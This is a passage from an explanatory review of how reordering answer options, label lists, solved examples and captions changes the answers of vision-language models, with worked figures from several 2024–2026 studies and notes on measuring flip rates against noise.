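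Rewording the prompt gives a different baseline, because it changes the text but not the order of anything in it. Khoramfar and colleagues paraphrased their instructions for diagnosing brain scans, and GPT-5.4 changed 5.6 percent of its diagnoses on one of the two types of scan. Swapping the two tumour labels also changed 5.6 percent (five of 90 patients), so label order had no more effect than an ordinary change of wording. MedGemma-27B, a model trained on medical material, changed 19.3 percent of its diagnoses after the paraphrase and 59.1 percent after the swap, a gap too wide to attribute to general sensitivity to wording.

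### Better models flip less, but still flip

Across the 18 models in Facet-Probe, more capable models tended to have lower flip rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between capability and flip rate. In the Qwen3.5-VL family, the average flip rate fell from 62 percent for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) to 31 percent for the largest (27 billion). Size made less difference in the InternVL3.5 family, where the flip rate was 42 percent for the model with 4 billion parameters and 39 percent for the one with 38 billion.

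The pattern is probably less reliable than the correlation suggests. Models from one family share training data and design, so the 18 models in the panel aren't all independent cases. Paruchuri and colleagues also estimated capability from the same trials that produced the flips. If a model answers a question correctly in five orders and wrongly in the sixth, that one mistake both lowers its accuracy and adds a flip.

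A model's stated confidence can understate how often its answer changes. In a separate test with medical questions, seven models rated their confidence from 0 to 1. If a model is 90 percent confident on average, a user might expect its answer to change on no more than 10 percent of questions. The models' answers changed more often than their confidence implied, by margins ranging from 8.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.1 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

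Facet-Probe offers less evidence about images than the word "multimodal" in the study's title may suggest. The averages for answer options, passages and documents all come from text-only datasets. Paruchuri and colleagues also tested option order on MathVision, a set of mathematical puzzles with images, but used it only in more specific analyses. Gemini-Pro 3.1 had a flip rate of 29 percent on MathVision, compared with 10 percent on MMLU-Pro. The gap may be because the puzzles are harder, so it doesn't show that images make a model more sensitive to option order.

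When the Gemini models chose a software tool from a list of descriptions, and the request made clear which tool it needed, reordering the descriptions changed none of 200 choices. With a harder set of requests, it changed more than half. Order sensitivity therefore depends on how clearly the rest of the prompt determines the answer.

### How scores stay stable while answers change

In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reordering the answer options changes how VLMs answer questions about videos. They gave three openly available models 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, with eight frames per video, and asked each question with the options in ten different orders. Across all models and benchmarks, 54.0 percent of the answers changed at least once, but no model's accuracy on any benchmark varied by more than 5.8 points between orders.

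Part of the high flip rate comes from the number of orders. Zhu and colleagues recalculated it with random selections from their ten:

| Orders compared | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 25.3% | 36.4% | 42.4% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 54.0% |

Testing two orders instead of ten can thus halve the reported flip rate, even with the same models and questions. The figure to compare with Facet-Probe's is 48.8 percent, although the two studies also differ in their models and material.

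Two checks indicate that little of the change was due to chance. Questions with three options have only six possible orders, so their ten draws included repeats. All 2,952 repeated prompts got the same answer as the first time. Zhu and colleagues also reran the ten orders separately and compared each question's most common answer with the one from the first run. It differed on 2.34 percent of questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, 3.67 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and none for InternVL2.5-8B. These percentages cannot be subtracted from 54.0, because the most common of ten answers varies less than a single answer. The repeated prompts are more direct evidence because the comparison is between single answers within one run.

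Many of the study's 289,000 passes through the models tested a different arbitrary choice, the exact moments at which software takes the eight frames. Slightly shifting those moments changed the most common answer on 18.7 percent of questions for Qwen3-VL-8B and 20.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, again with little effect on accuracy.

Accuracy can stay the same because gains and losses cancel. Suppose that a new order turns *b* right answers into wrong ones and *f* wrong answers into right ones, and replaces *w* wrong answers with other wrong ones. Among *n* questions,

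$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{f-b}{n}, \qquad \text{share of changed answers} = \frac{f+b+w}{n}$$

With 1,000 questions, *b* = 120, *f* = 110 and *w* = 90, the model changes 32 percent of its answers and loses one percentage point of accuracy, and a benchmark table would show only that loss.

Zhu and colleagues found that 39.2 percent of the answers that were right in one order were wrong in at least one other. In a single order, the models got 56.0 percent of the questions right on average, but they got only 34.0 percent right in every order. When two models are close, even a small change in accuracy can reverse their ranking, as happened with InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B in one of the ten orders on two of the three benchmarks.

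The video made the answers more stable, but the flip rate of Qwen3-VL-8B was still 50.3 percent. Without the video, the flip rate rose to 79.9 percent and accuracy fell from 57.7 to 38.5 percent.

Because both conditions contain the same questions, testers should compare them question by question. McNemar's test excludes questions with the same result in both conditions and checks whether the split between *f* and *b* is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. The bootstrap redraws the questions at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. This shows how much the difference depends on the particular questions used.

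McNemar's test can miss changes in individual answers that nearly cancel out, as Hanna and Feng's comparison of ways to prompt GPT-4.1 mini shows. In one version, the model first wrote an answer without seeing the options and then matched it to one of them. This turned 73 right answers wrong and 70 wrong answers right, out of 1,140. The test correctly found no evidence of a change in accuracy (*p* = 0.87), even though 143 answers had switched between right and wrong. A tester who wants to know about stability has to report the flip rate as well.

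### A changed answer is not yet a copied order

Even a flip rate far above the noise establishes only order sensitivity. Order leakage also requires the new answers to move towards the positions in the list. Suppose a tester gives two models 100 photographs, in sets of four with four captions each. Both models match every photograph correctly when the captions are in matching order, and both repeat their answers exactly when the prompt stays the same. The tester then deranges the captions:

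| Result after the derangement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs still matched correctly | 60 | 60 |
| Changed to the caption in the photograph's place | 36 | 13 |
| Changed to another wrong caption | 4 | 27 |

Both models have a flip rate of 40 percent and lose 40 points of accuracy. A model that chose at random among the three wrong captions would pick the one in the same position as the photograph a third of the time, or about 13 times in 40. Model B picks it 13 times, so the new order disrupts its answers but Model B isn't copying the sequence. Model A picks it 36 times. If *x* of Model A's changed answers are copies and the rest are random, then *x* + (40 − *x*)/3 = 36, which gives *x* = 34.

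Hanna and Feng's results show a similar contrast for position bias. Besides the flip rate, they measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the position of the correct option, using the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered directly, its flip rate was 54.7 percent and the standard deviation was 5.56 points. When it reasoned first, the flip rate was almost the same, at 53.3 percent, but the standard deviation fell to 0.81 points, so accuracy hardly depended on position.

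Paruchuri and colleagues had three language models classify 225 of the flips by cause. The models attributed 18 percent to the position of an item and 59 percent to unstable reasoning about the content. This is weak evidence, because the models were given only summaries of the answers and their classifications agreed only moderately. The sample also includes image questions drawn before those that refer to positions were removed.

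The video study gives a firmer indication. Zhu and colleagues found that, across the ten orders, models chose their most common option 81 percent of the time on average and their most common letter 46 percent of the time. With four options, a model that always chose the same option would still be expected to choose its most common letter about 42 percent of the time, because ten random orders don't spread that option evenly across the letters. On Video-MME, where every question has four options, both Qwen models chose their most common letter 44 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues detected a preference for certain letters, but most of the changed answers in their study cannot have come from models that kept choosing the same place in the list.

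## Do models follow the order of label lists and example answers?

When a model labels a single image, it picks one item from a list, so its answer can't reproduce the list's order as it could with the four photographs and four captions. The model can still favour one position in the list, and if the correct label is always in that position, its answers will be scored as correct. To detect this, a tester has to reorder the labels and record the position of each answer. Most studies of label lists record only how many answers change.

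### Two tumours, named in either order

In the brain-scan study by Khoramfar and colleagues, half of the 90 patients had glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread to the brain from another organ. Every patient had contrast-enhanced scans, which highlight active tumour tissue, and T2 scans, which show swelling well. The models had to name one of the two diagnoses or answer "unsure". The standard prompt named glioblastoma before metastasis. The altered prompt reversed the two names in both the instruction and the answer format, while the scans stayed the same.

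Besides flip rates, the study reports how many correct diagnoses each model lost and whether the changed diagnoses ended up right, wrong or unsure. These counts determine the accuracy after the swap and the share of patients whom a model diagnosed correctly in both orders:

| Model and type of scan | Changed diagnoses | Correct, glioblastoma first | Correct, metastasis first | Correct in both orders |
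|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, contrast | 59.1% | 63.6% | 60.2% | 35.2% |
| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 67.8% | 47.8% | 42.2% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, contrast | 14.4% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 16.7% | 45.6% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4, contrast | 5.6% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 11.1% | 52.2% | 58.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, contrast | 6.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
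| Gemini-2.5-Pro, T2 | 11.1% | 63.3% | 61.1% | 57.8% |

After the swap, MedGemma-27B changed more than half of its diagnoses on both types of scan, yet its accuracy fell by only 3.4 and 5.6 points. The last column is a better measure of its ability, because it counts a patient only if the diagnosis stays the same after the swap. The swap made much less difference to the other three models. With metastasis listed first, GPT-5.4 diagnosed two more patients correctly on the contrast-enhanced scans and six more on the T2 scans.

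When there are two labels with equal numbers of patients, accuracy is a poor way to detect whether a model favours a position in the list. A model that ignores the scans and always names the tumour listed first is right for 45 of the 90 patients in either order, even though reversing the order changes every diagnosis.

The direction of the changes would show up in how often a model names each tumour. Leaving "unsure" aside, let *x* be the share of patients for whom the model names the first-listed tumour in both orders, and *y* the share for whom it names the second-listed tumour in both. The flip rate is then *F* = *x* + *y*. Let *D* be the share of glioblastoma answers when glioblastoma comes first minus the share when it comes second. This difference equals *x* − *y*, so

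$$x = \frac{F + D}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{F - D}{2}$$

If a model has a flip rate of 60 percent and names glioblastoma 50 percentage points more often when it is listed first (*D* = 50), then it chose whichever label came first for 55 percent of the patients and whichever came second for 5 percent. If the flip rate is the same but *D* is zero, it did each for 30 percent of the patients and favors neither position overall.

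Khoramfar and colleagues don't report *D*, and their other figures can't replace it. On the contrast-enhanced scans, 22 of MedGemma-27B's changed diagnoses ended up right and 21 wrong. In a sample with equal numbers of both tumours, either a strong preference for one position or instability that favours neither would produce such a balance.

There is one hint that the effect of order is systematic. Among patients who got a tumour diagnosis from MedGemma-27B in both orders, a little over half got a different tumour the second time, about what two unrelated guesses would produce. But the model wasn't simply guessing afresh with each prompt, since paraphrasing the instructions changed far fewer diagnoses than swapping the order did (27.8 percent against 67.8 percent on the T2 scans, for example). A preference for one position could plausibly explain this, but the published figures neither confirm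 nor exclude it.

However, a preference for a place in the list can't fully explain these changes. On the T2 scans, the answers for at least 11 patients went from "unsure" to a wrong diagnosis when the two tumour labels swapped places, although "unsure" stayed last. With Qwen3-VL-32B, 10 of the 15 diagnoses that changed on the same scans became "unsure". The order of two labels can thus affect whether a model gives a diagnosis or answers "unsure".

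Reordering only the instruction or only the answer format had small effects on the contrast-enhanced scans, as it did on the T2 scans. GPT-5.4 changed 7.8 percent of its diagnoses when only the instruction was reordered and 4.4 percent when only the format was. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 12.2 and 8.9 percent. Khoramfar and colleagues ran this comparison only on these two models, so it doesn't show which list caused the much larger effect on MedGemma-27B.

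They also repeated the swap with another diagnosis, asking the models to tell high-grade from low-grade gliomas in 100 patients from a public dataset. GPT-5.4 changed 3 percent of its answers on contrast-enhanced scans and 12 percent on T2 scans, and Qwen3-VL-32B changed 6 and 15 percent. The modest sensitivity of these two general models is therefore not limited to one hospital sample or one pair of tumour names. MedGemma-27B was not tested, so it is unknown whether its extreme sensitivity also carries over.

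### A pull towards the last label

Better evidence of a direction comes from visual entailment, a task in which a model must say how a sentence relates to an image. "Entailment" means that the image gives enough evidence for the sentence, "contradiction" that the image conflicts with it, and "neutral" that the image doesn't settle the matter. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, gave Llama 3.2 11B Vision about 14,700 pairs of images and sentences, with the labels in all six possible orders. They broke down the answers by label for two of these orders:

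| Label | True share | Answers, order entailment, contradiction, neutral | Answers, order contradiction, neutral, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 35.4% | 57.1% | 82.7% |
| Contradiction | 38.8% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Neutral | 25.8% | 33.4% | 10.8% |

Entailment gained 25.6 points when it moved from first to last place, and neutral lost 22.6 points when it moved out of last place. A preference for the last label would produce both changes, and Pitta and colleagues compare the result to the recency effects known from text models.

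Over all six orders, 51.7 percent of the pairs received more than one answer, so at most that share can have changed between the two orders in the table. At least 25.6 percent of the pairs must have changed to entailment, the label that had moved to the end. Entailment therefore received at least about half of the changes between these two orders. This is a large pull towards the last position, though two orders are not enough to tell whether contradiction would have gained as much from being last.

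Accuracy again gave little sign of the order effect, at 44.5 percent in the first order and 41.3 percent in the second. Both figures are not far above the 38.8 percent that a model would score by always answering "contradiction". The average over all six orders was 41.0 percent, so the other four averaged about 40. When Pitta and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if at least four of the six answers were right, accuracy fell to 33.7 percent, so the model got at most that share of pairs right in every order.

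The model also had a separate preference for "entailment", wherever that label stood in the list. With a black image in place of each photograph, it answered "entailment" 84.2 percent of the time when the label came first and 90.0 percent when it came last. This preference therefore came from the text. Moving the label to the end added only 5.8 points, perhaps because there were so few other answers left to change.

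Randomly cropped photographs don't have that limitation. With these, the share of entailment answers rose from 46.5 to 58.6 percent when entailment moved to the end of the list. This gain of 12.1 points was less than half the gain with whole photographs. Moving entailment from first to last also raised accuracy from 34.4 to 38.0 percent, whereas it lowered accuracy with whole photographs. These results don't fit a simple account in which the model relies more on the order of the list when the image is less informative.

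One published example suggests that the order changed which label the model chose but not what it recognised in the image. The sentence was "A woman carrying a stick", and the image matched it. When entailment came first, the model answered "contradiction" but explained that the image confirmed the sentence. When entailment came last, it gave the right label and much the same explanation. These explanations are weak evidence of recognition, though, because the model wrote equally confident ones for black images. Given a black rectangle and the sentence "2 basketball players", it described two people in basketball jerseys.

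### Eight emotions in three orders

Longer lists allow a different comparison, in which related labels stand together or apart. Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, asked seven models which emotion an image evokes. Their collection of about 9,000 images combined five datasets, four of which use the same eight labels. The standard prompt listed these alphabetically, which mixes pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Two other prompts grouped them:

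| Order | Labels |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical | amusement, anger, awe, contentment, disgust, excitement, fear, sadness |
| Positive first | amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness |
| Negative first | anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, awe, contentment, excitement |

The openly available models, from the LLaVA, LLaVA-Next and Qwen-VL families, scored lower when the negative emotions came first, but GPT-4o was unaffected. LLaVA and LLaVA-Next scored slightly higher when the positive emotions came first. The metric was weighted F1, which combines the share of answers with a given label that are right and the share of images with that label that the model finds. Bhattacharyya and Wang averaged the scores over datasets and model sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate any single model is under its worst order.

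They did, however, measure the direction of the errors. Positive bias is the probability that a model gives a positive label to an image whose correct label is negative, and negative bias is the reverse. A model that favours the start of the list should show more positive bias when the positive emotions come first and more negative bias when the negative emotions come first, while a model that favours the end should show the opposite.

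Bhattacharyya and Wang found neither. For the open models, positive bias generally rose in both grouped orders, and negative bias generally fell in both, except in LLaVA-Next. Grouping the labels by sentiment seems to have mattered more than which group came first. Label order still affected the answers, but it generally shifted them toward positive labels rather than toward a particular position in the list.

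The experiment can't rule out a preference for individual positions in the list, because the labels within each group stayed in alphabetical order, so "sadness" never came first and "amusement" never came last. It also didn't include another list that mixed the two groups, which would show whether the alphabetical order was unusual.

The label list influences the answers even when its order isn't changed. With the alphabetical list, most models leaned towards positive emotions, but they leaned towards negative ones when Bhattacharyya and Wang left out the labels and let them answer with any emotion word. GPT-4o was the exception. All models scored considerably better with a list, so removing it is a poor way to avoid order effects. Asking about one label at a time keeps the labels but removes their order.

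Emotion labels also overlap, so when an answer changes from "fear" to "anger", both may be defensible. Human raters reviewed about 500 of the models' errors. They often preferred the model's label to the dataset's when the two were close in sentiment and intensity, but mostly sided with the dataset when the model had confused a positive emotion with a negative one. The bias measures count only this second kind of error, so ambiguous labels are unlikely to explain the whole effect of the grouping.

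### Answer options for questions about images

Multiple-choice questions have a new list for every image, and the models normally answer with a letter. Here the test of every possible order has a longer history. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* applied it to 13 early VLMs, taking the letter with the highest probability as the answer. For each question, the software went through the orders of the options until the model made a mistake, and a question counted as correct only if no order produced one. Four of the models illustrate the range of results. A-OKVQA and SEED-Bench are both sets of questions about images, here with four options each:

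| Model | A-OKVQA, original order | A-OKVQA, every order | SEED-Bench, original order | SEED-Bench, every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 52.9% | 0.1% | 38.4% | 5.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 83.3% | 47.3% | 61.5% | 19.0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 77.9% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 28.8% |
| Emu2-Chat | 81.9% | 63.7% | 62.1% | 38.0% |

LLaVA-v1.5-13B had the highest score of the four models on A-OKVQA in the original order, but it came third when the answers had to hold in every order. These models are now old, and their scores are not a guide to how current models perform. The change in ranking still shows that comparing models on a single order can be misleading.

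The study counts a result as below chance when it falls under 25 percent, and more than half of the experiments did. That threshold is too high for a score that requires the right answer in every order. A model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right in one order, but four options have 24 orders, and the chance of guessing right in all of them is practically zero. A model that always answers "A" also scores zero. A score of 19 percent is therefore poor, but far better than guessing.

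The study argues from experiments with text-only models that a preference for certain letters or positions can't explain the collapse. Llama 2 7B did show a clear position bias, answering 60.0 percent of the questions correctly when the right option was always A and 30.7 percent when it was always C. When the options rotated one step at a time, so that the right one appeared in every position, 27.3 percent of the questions were answered correctly in every rotation. Only 6.2 percent were answered correctly in all 24 possible orders. The further loss seems to come from the arrangement of the wrong options.

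That argument is incomplete, because a fixed preference for certain places can also cause failures that rotation misses. Suppose a model gives the right option 5 points for its content, its closest rival 3.5 points and the other two options almost nothing. It then adds 1 point for place A and subtracts 1 for place D. If the starting order puts the rival directly before the right option, the right option wins in all four rotations. But if the rival is at A and the right option is at D, the rival wins by 4.5 points to 4. Testing every order would reveal this failure.

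The study's conclusion has stronger support from its test of PriDe, which estimates how much a model favours each option letter and corrects the probabilities accordingly. If a fixed preference were the main cause, the correction should have restored most of the lost accuracy. It raised the every-order score only from 6.2 to 6.4 percent for Llama 2 7B and from 18.3 to 19.3 percent for Llama 2 13B. In these text models, position bias was real but accounted for little of the instability. The study didn't include the same analysis for its VLMs, so the table above shows instability but doesn't identify a preference for any letter or position.

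In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) evaluated fourteen newer VLMs on three sets of multiple-choice questions with images: MMMU, CVQA and MMBench. The models' answers depended on the order of the options and on the order of the image and the text, which agrees with the audit by Paruchuri and colleagues. Wei and colleagues call this positional bias, but a dependence on order doesn't by itself show a preference for one position.

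The effect of option order probably also depends on how hard the options are to tell apart. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas, 2025) studies whether VLMs favour particular letters or positions, using easy, medium and hard questions whose options are increasingly similar in meaning. This separates cases that an ordinary benchmark mixes. Even a strong preference for the letter A may never decide an answer if the wrong options are absurd, but a weak preference can if two options are nearly equivalent.

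Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) show in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* how much the wrong options can change a score. They asked GPT-4o to name the object in 625 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Against the original ImageNet labels, it scored 99.6 percent with three randomly chosen wrong options, 90.7 percent with wrong options that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7 percent with all 1,000 class names in the prompt.

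Kisel and colleagues repeated the four-option tests with the options in different orders, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for these two averages were at most ±0.22 points. Option order evidently had little effect on GPT-4o's average score in this task. As with the video questions of Zhu and colleagues, we can't tell from a steady average how many individual answers changed.

With the list of 1,000 names, the models also gave names that weren't on the list, an error that is rare with short lists. GPT-4o did this for 5.3 percent of the images and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8 percent. These answers can't come from copying a place in the list, so a tester who studies order effects with long lists should count them separately from wrong names that were on the list.

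### Several images in one request

To save time and money, users often send several images in one request and ask for a label for each. Kisel and colleagues tested whether this affects the answers by sending 1, 5 or 10 images at a time. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o barely changed with batch size or an image's position in the batch. LLaVA-OneVision was much less accurate with larger batches, especially on images late in the batch. Kisel and colleagues therefore used batches of 10 for the first two models and single images for LLaVA-OneVision.

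The decline shows that an image's position can affect how well a model labels it, but not that the model prefers certain labels or copies an order. LLaVA-OneVision might process the later images less well, or it might recognise them and assign the labels to the wrong images. Analysing the wrong answers could distinguish these explanations, because in the second case many would be correct labels for neighbouring images.

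Batches carry a further risk when the source file is sorted by class. Splitting such a file into groups of ten can put ten images of the same class in one request. A model that recognises the first image and repeats its answer nine times then scores 100 percent on that request. The model would be copying its own earlier answer, which is already in the text, like an example answer. This is another informative order, and shuffling the file before splitting it removes it.

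### Solved examples and the answers they contain

Many prompts deliberately include a few solved examples before the new case, a method called in-context learning. Each example has an image, any accompanying text and the correct answer. The model's parameters don't change, so everything it learns about the task comes from reading the examples, but it could also copy the answers they contain.

In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) found that two early open models, IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo, tended to copy the answer of the last example in the prompt when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the new case. A retrieval method called RICES picked these examples from the training data, while other prompts contained randomly chosen examples. The tasks were captioning, classification and answering questions about images.

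This apparent pull towards a position could also be a pull towards similarity, because RICES arranges the examples by increasing similarity and so puts the one most like the new case last. Suppose the new image shows a teapot and the retrieved examples show a jug, a kettle and another teapot, in that order. A model that copies the last answer would correctly write "teapot", but so would a model that copies the answer of the most similar example. If the three examples were reversed, the first model would write "jug" and the second would still write "teapot".

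The arrangement makes the order informative, just as leaving the captions unshuffled does in the matching task. It may also be a sensible design, since it puts the most useful example where the model is most likely to use it. But evaluators could credit the model with learning from examples when it repeats an answer that the retrieval software has already found. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues found that models with retrieved examples did no better than a simple majority vote among the examples' answers.

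Majority voting and copying the last answer are different shortcuts. If the examples' answers are "cat", "cat", "cat" and "dog", a model that follows the majority answers "cat", while a model that copies the last answer says "dog". Shuffling the examples doesn't change the majority, so a tester who sees no effect from shuffling can't conclude that the model uses the image.

To test which parts of the examples affected the models' answers, Bertini Baldassini and colleagues altered one part at a time, mostly with IDEFICS and 16 examples. For questions about images, removing the example images or replacing them with random ones lowered the score by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Replacing the example questions with random ones lowered it by 9.5 points on average. The images mattered much more in captioning and classification, where replacing them with random ones drastically reduced the benefit of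 randomly chosen examples.

With retrieved examples, even that difference disappeared. Replacing the retrieved images with random ones did no significant harm as long as the retrieved answers remained, while keeping the images and replacing the answers with random ones caused a significant drop in performance. The useful information was therefore in the answers. These experiments did not test whether the model uses the new image it has to label, and a model may do so even if it ignores the example images.

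The order of examples and other context can also determine whether a model succeeds. Tan, Chu and colleagues (2024) reordered contexts of text, images or text-image pairs in *Order Matters: Exploring Order Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (not the meme study with the same short title). Depending on the order, performance ranged from advanced to no better than random guessing. The models attended especially to the beginning and end of the context. Placing important content there improved results by an average of 14.7 percent in matching videos with captions and 17.8 percent in answering questions about images.

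This position effect differs from a preference for the first or last answer. Moving the decisive video frame to the beginning helps if the model attends more to the beginning, even if it copies nothing. To get these gains, a user also has to know which content is important before the model answers, and users often don't.

The entailment experiments offer a more direct look at example order, because each example there stands for one label. Pitta and colleagues put three solved examples into the prompt, one per label, and compared three orders of the examples under both of their label lists. The share of "neutral" answers depended on where the neutral example stood:

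| Order of the examples | "Neutral" answers, entailment first in the label list | "Neutral" answers, entailment last in the label list |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, entailment, neutral | 16.0% | 5.2% |
| Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 18.7% | 13.0% |
| Neutral, entailment, contradiction | 25.7% | 24.0% |

The model answered "neutral" most often when the neutral example came first, which is evidence against it copying the last example. Without examples, the same model leaned towards the last label in the list. A model's preference for the first or last place is apparently not fixed and can differ between two lists in the same prompt. These results are tentative because each comes from a single run with one random choice of examples, and the neutral example was never in the middle.

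With three examples, accuracy was highest, at 48.7 percent, when the contradiction example came first and entailment came last in the label list. When the neutral example came first, accuracy was 42 and 43 percent under the two lists. The examples also seemed to reduce the influence of the label list, but not reliably, since the first row of the table still shows a threefold difference.

Pitta and colleagues tried to cancel such effects by balancing six examples, so that each label appeared once in each half and the first and last examples had different labels. The model then answered "neutral" 79.6 percent of the time under one label list and 70.5 percent under the other, and its accuracy fell to 35.0 and 36.5 percent. Both scores are lower than if it had always answered "contradiction". They tested only one order of the six examples, so it isn't clear whether the order or the number of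 examples caused these changes.

### Sample answers inside the format

Prompts that contain no solved cases may still include a sample answer to show the model which format to use. Bhattacharyya and Wang's emotion prompts had a placeholder where the emotion should go, so the models had no particular label to copy. The brain-scan prompt had the models list the numbers of the slices that showed the tumour, and its sample answer contained specific numbers they could copy (14, 15 and 16).

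A model could have repeated these three numbers for every patient. Its answers would often have been partly right, since the typical patient had about 20 slices and tumours span several adjacent ones. Khoramfar and colleagues didn't vary the sample numbers, but their results allow a rough check for copying. They measured the overlap between the model's list and the experts' by dividing the number of slices on both lists by the number on at least one. On the contrast-enhanced scans, the median patient had 8 slices with visible tumour. For that patient, copying the three numbers would give an overlap of at most 3/8, or 0.375, and only if all three slices showed tumour.

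On those scans, the average overlap was 0.77 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 0.72 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Qwen3-VL-32B, which is far too high for these models to have copied the sample numbers for every patient. MedGemma-27B averaged 0.43, which makes copying for every patient unlikely but is consistent with copying for some. Changing the sample numbers from one prompt to the next would settle the question, because a model that copies them would change its answers to match.

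## Do models repeat the order in which events or captions are described?

A model asked to put several descriptions in order can repeat the order in the prompt, as in the example with four photographs. In some tests the model ranks captions by accuracy, and in others it arranges events in time. The correct order can be determined only from the pictures, but a model can also guess the usual order of a recipe or story without looking at them.

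### Ranking three captions for one video

Choong and colleagues built VidHal from 1,000 short videos with three captions each. One caption is accurate, one contains a moderate error and one a serious error. If the video shows a person kicking a ball, the wrong captions might describe the person throwing or juggling it. The captions appear in random order as A, B and C, and the model ranks them from most to least accurate. It either ranks all three at once or compares them in pairs, and the testers then combine the pairwise results into a ranking.

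The score gives partial credit. The accurate caption is worth *r* = 3 points, the moderately wrong one 2 and the seriously wrong one 1, and a caption counts for less the lower the model ranks it. With *j* for the rank,

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{r_j}{\log(j+1)}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{D - D_{\text{reversed}}}{D_{\text{correct}} - D_{\text{reversed}}}$$

The six possible rankings then score as follows:

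| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| accurate, moderate, serious | 1 |
| accurate, serious, moderate | 0.87 |
| moderate, accurate, serious | 0.63 |
| moderate, serious, accurate | 0.37 |
| serious, accurate, moderate | 0.13 |
| serious, moderate, accurate | 0 |

These values average 0.5. VidHal spreads its correct answers evenly over the six orders of the letters, so a model that writes A, B, C for every video scores about 0.5, as does a model that guesses. A score near 0.5 therefore can't show whether a model copies the order of the list.

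The regurgitation rate is the largest share of videos for which a model gives the same order. It distinguishes a model that copies from one that guesses. The rate would be about 17 percent for a model that answers at random or one that orders every video correctly, but 100 percent for a model that never changes its answer. Choong and colleagues found high rates in many models. The letters follow the order of the list, so a model that copies the list always answers A, B, C. Counting that answer would show whether the repeated order is the list's own.

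Ranking all three captions at once was much harder than comparing pairs for some models and no harder for others:

| Model | All at once | All at once, complete answers only | In pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.505 | – | 0.480 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.475 | too few answers | 0.827 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.620 |
| VideoLLaMA2 7B | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.826 |
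| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.826 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.861 |

InternVL2.5 8B's drop from 0.827 to 0.475 is mostly a failure of format, so it is weak evidence that the model can judge captions but repeats a fixed order when it has to rank them. More than 95 percent of its full rankings were invalid. Many models wrote incomplete answers, such as a single letter. A model that names only the best caption has ignored the instructions without copying an order. Any regurgitation rate for InternVL2.5 8B can rest on no more than about 50 complete rankings.

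LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B is a better case, because its score stays the same when only complete answers count. It did little better than chance with all three captions at once and about 0.1 better in pairs. The difference could come from copying or from the greater difficulty of weighing three captions together. Order can also affect comparisons in pairs. If the pairs keep the order of the list, a model that always picks the first caption of a pair will rank the captions A, B, C.

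The prompt for the full ranking also contains a fixed sample answer, "B, A, C", which a model could copy instead of the list. Choong and colleagues don't separate these two possibilities. They tried five versions of the prompt with three different sample answers, but they changed the wording at the same time and report only the scores. LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B scored 0.518 and 0.377 with two prompts that share the sample "B, A, C", and 0.550 and 0.366 with two that share "A, C, B", so the wording evidently mattered a great deal. It is impossible to tell from these scores whether the model copied the samples, because a model that copied any one of them for every video would score about 0.5.

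Another of their experiments came close to showing whether models copy the order of the captions. They gave three models the captions in one fixed order for all videos, then repeated this for every other order. A copying model would score 1 when the captions always ran from accurate to seriously wrong, and 0 when they ran the other way. In the remaining four runs, it would produce the other values in the table of rankings. The scores varied with the order, most for VideoLLaMA2 7B and least for the 72B version. But Choong and colleagues report only how widely the scores varied, which establishes that the models are sensitive to order. To show copying, one would have to match each score to the order that produced it.

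There is also evidence that some answers depend little on most of the video. When a single frame replaced the whole video, VideoLLaMA2 7B gave the same answer in 70 percent of cases. The rate was similar for answers that were originally wrong (71 percent) and right (67 percent). This would happen if the model always repeated one order, but also if it based its judgement on one frame.

### Recipes shown in the wrong order

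The captions in VidHal mostly have no usual order, so a model that doesn't use the video can rely on little except the layout of the prompt. The steps in instructional videos usually do have one. Using their rearranged cooking videos, Sethuraman and colleagues asked models which action came first, which came last, or which of four sequences matched the video. They also asked these questions with an all-black video and with an unrelated one. Each question had four options. For the rearranged videos, one option was correct, one matched the order in the original recipe, and two were distractors. For the black and unrelated videos, the correct option was that the question couldn't be answered from the video.

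| | Rearranged video | Unrelated video | Black video | Errors that pick the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
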